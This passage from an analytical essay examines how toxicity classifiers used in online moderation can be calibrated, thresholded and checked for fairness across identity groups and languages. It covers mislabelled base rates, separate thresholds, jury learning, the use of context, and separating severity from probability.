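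The argument works less well for moderation than for weather. Comments about gay people have a high base rate of abuse, so a gay man who writes harmlessly about his own life is more likely to be wrongly flagged because of what his abusers write. Equalizing false positive rates would protect him better, but it would require a higher threshold for comments about gay people, which would leave more of the abuse up. Calibration alone can't determine whether he would prefer that trade-off, and other gay users might choose differently.

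Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ between groups may be the best option in some cases. For moderation, I think this depends on what happens after a flag.

If a flag deletes the comment, the false positive rate is the chance that a harmless comment will be deleted. If a flag only sends the comment to a moderator, unequal false positive rates do less damage, and equal precision lets moderators trust flags on comments about each group equally.

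### When the base rate itself is wrong

Raters called 28.4% of the comments toxic, but they may have been wrong. Suppose 84 of the 284 "toxic" comments were really harmless, and the system flagged them as often as the others. About 59 of the flags counted as correct would then be mistakes. The true false positive rate would be about 14% and the true precision 56%, but the site would still measure 6.9% and 80%. Raters could also miss coded abuse, in which case the true base rate would be higher.

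Chouldechova describes the same problem in criminal justice, where researchers can observe who is arrested again but not who reoffends. Multicalibration doesn't solve it, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed it to prevent bias that arises while a program learns from data, not bias already in the data. If raters call harmless African American English toxic, a perfectly multicalibrated classifier will predict those toxic ratings.

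Each fault therefore needs its own repair:

| Fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Scores are too extreme for everyone | One temperature |
| Abuse is rarer than the scores assume | Base-rate correction |
| Scores are too high for a known group or language | Separate calibration or multicalibration |
| Harmful and harmless texts get similar scores | A better classifier, more training data or context |
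| Raters mislabelled a dialect or group | New labels |
| The category treats a mild insult like a death threat | A new definition and a separate severity score |
| Groups attract different amounts of abuse | A decision about which errors to equalise |

### Separate thresholds

*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives the best theoretical case for separate thresholds. If the scores are true probabilities, the most accurate way to meet several common fairness requirements is to adjust the threshold by one number per group, even when the groups overlap.

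This is easiest to try with languages, because a program can usually identify the language of a text. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested models on users' requests in 51 languages, though not on moderation. Keeping errors among the accepted answers within 5% required thresholds ranging from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on the language.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), also on other tasks, chose thresholds that gave 95% accuracy in English. The same thresholds gave 90% in Tamil, twice the error rate. Separate thresholds for each language brought average accuracy back to 94.9% with 500 labelled examples per language, and to 93.7% with only 50. But the models could then decide only 60% of the Tamil cases automatically, compared with 85% in English. A platform with few Tamil-speaking moderators may not be able to review the rest.

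The evidence for identity groups is discouraging. Surana's separate thresholds reduced the gap in error rates for comments mentioning white people only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and widened it for comments mentioning Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. The classifier often failed to separate harmful from harmless comments within a group. It gave the harmless comment "His skin is white like the Clintons" a score of 0.91, and a threshold high enough to allow that comment would also allow a lot of abuse.

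Separate thresholds work better when a classifier ranks comments correctly within a group but scores them all too high. They can also be used against a group, as Meta's lower threshold for Palestinian comments showed, so a platform that uses them should be able to explain each one.

### Whose judgement should the score predict?

A classifier could report both the estimated share of people who would object to a text and the uncertainty of that estimate. These two scores would help distinguish a joke that divides readers from slang missing from the classifier's training data. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifiers showed that training on the shares of raters' votes is practical.

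The main objection is that a share gives every rater the same weight. Suppose 5% of raters belong to a group, and only they recognise a coded slur against it. The correct share is 0.05, so almost any threshold would leave the slur up.

Jury learning tries to solve this by predicting how each individual rater would label a text. The operator chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system reports that jury's predicted verdict. If half the jurors belonged to the targeted group, the slur would score about 0.5. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ participants were more likely to call comments toxic, which suggests that the choice of jurors would matter.

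But members of a group often disagree. When Chance and colleagues asked Black raters about posts containing the n-word, the raters agreed with each other barely more than they would have at random. A model of "Black raters" could therefore give a precise-looking answer to a question on which Black people are divided. Whoever chooses the jury is also deciding whose objections should count, and data on raters can't determine that.

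### Context and written policies

Without context, no classifier can reliably score a post that contains a reclaimed slur. A platform could give the classifier the earlier messages or describe the relationship between the poster and the recipient. Raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment judged tweets differently when they knew more about the author.

Asking users to disclose their race or sexuality would be intrusive, though, and abusers could lie. More context doesn't always help a model. Showing Claude Haiku the previous comment increased the false rise in its toxicity scores.

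Past moderation decisions are another kind of context. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both can read a written policy and similar past cases, but they return a choice or a probability instead of an explanation. Past cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule and distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones. An operator who looked only at the number of flags could mistake that change for an improvement.

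Operators of policy-reading classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard can easily replace a faulty definition, and Gemini's results in the Bluesky test are the best evidence that the approach can work. But Chance and Chang's test with definitions of reclaimed slurs showed that a model may not apply even a clear policy equally well to everyone. A classifier that returns only yes or no also gives the operator no probability to calibrate. Jev returns one, but Mazzoni and Failla found that its confidence wasn't consistently calibrated, so a site would still need labelled examples from each group to check it.

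### Separating probability from severity

Recalibration can make a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance that a message is a threat, but it doesn't measure how bad the threat would be. A system that reports severity separately can act on a possible threat at a lower probability than on a possible insult. Training on severity levels also improved BingoGuard's detection, which is some evidence for this approach.

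Severity labels can be biased too. If raters consider the same insult more severe in African American English than in standard English, the system will use a lower threshold for African American English even when its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Operators would have to check severity ratings across groups as carefully as probabilities, but there is no observed frequency to check the ratings against. They could ask raters to compare matched texts, but they would still have to decide whose comparisons to trust and how many missed insults are as bad as one missed threat.
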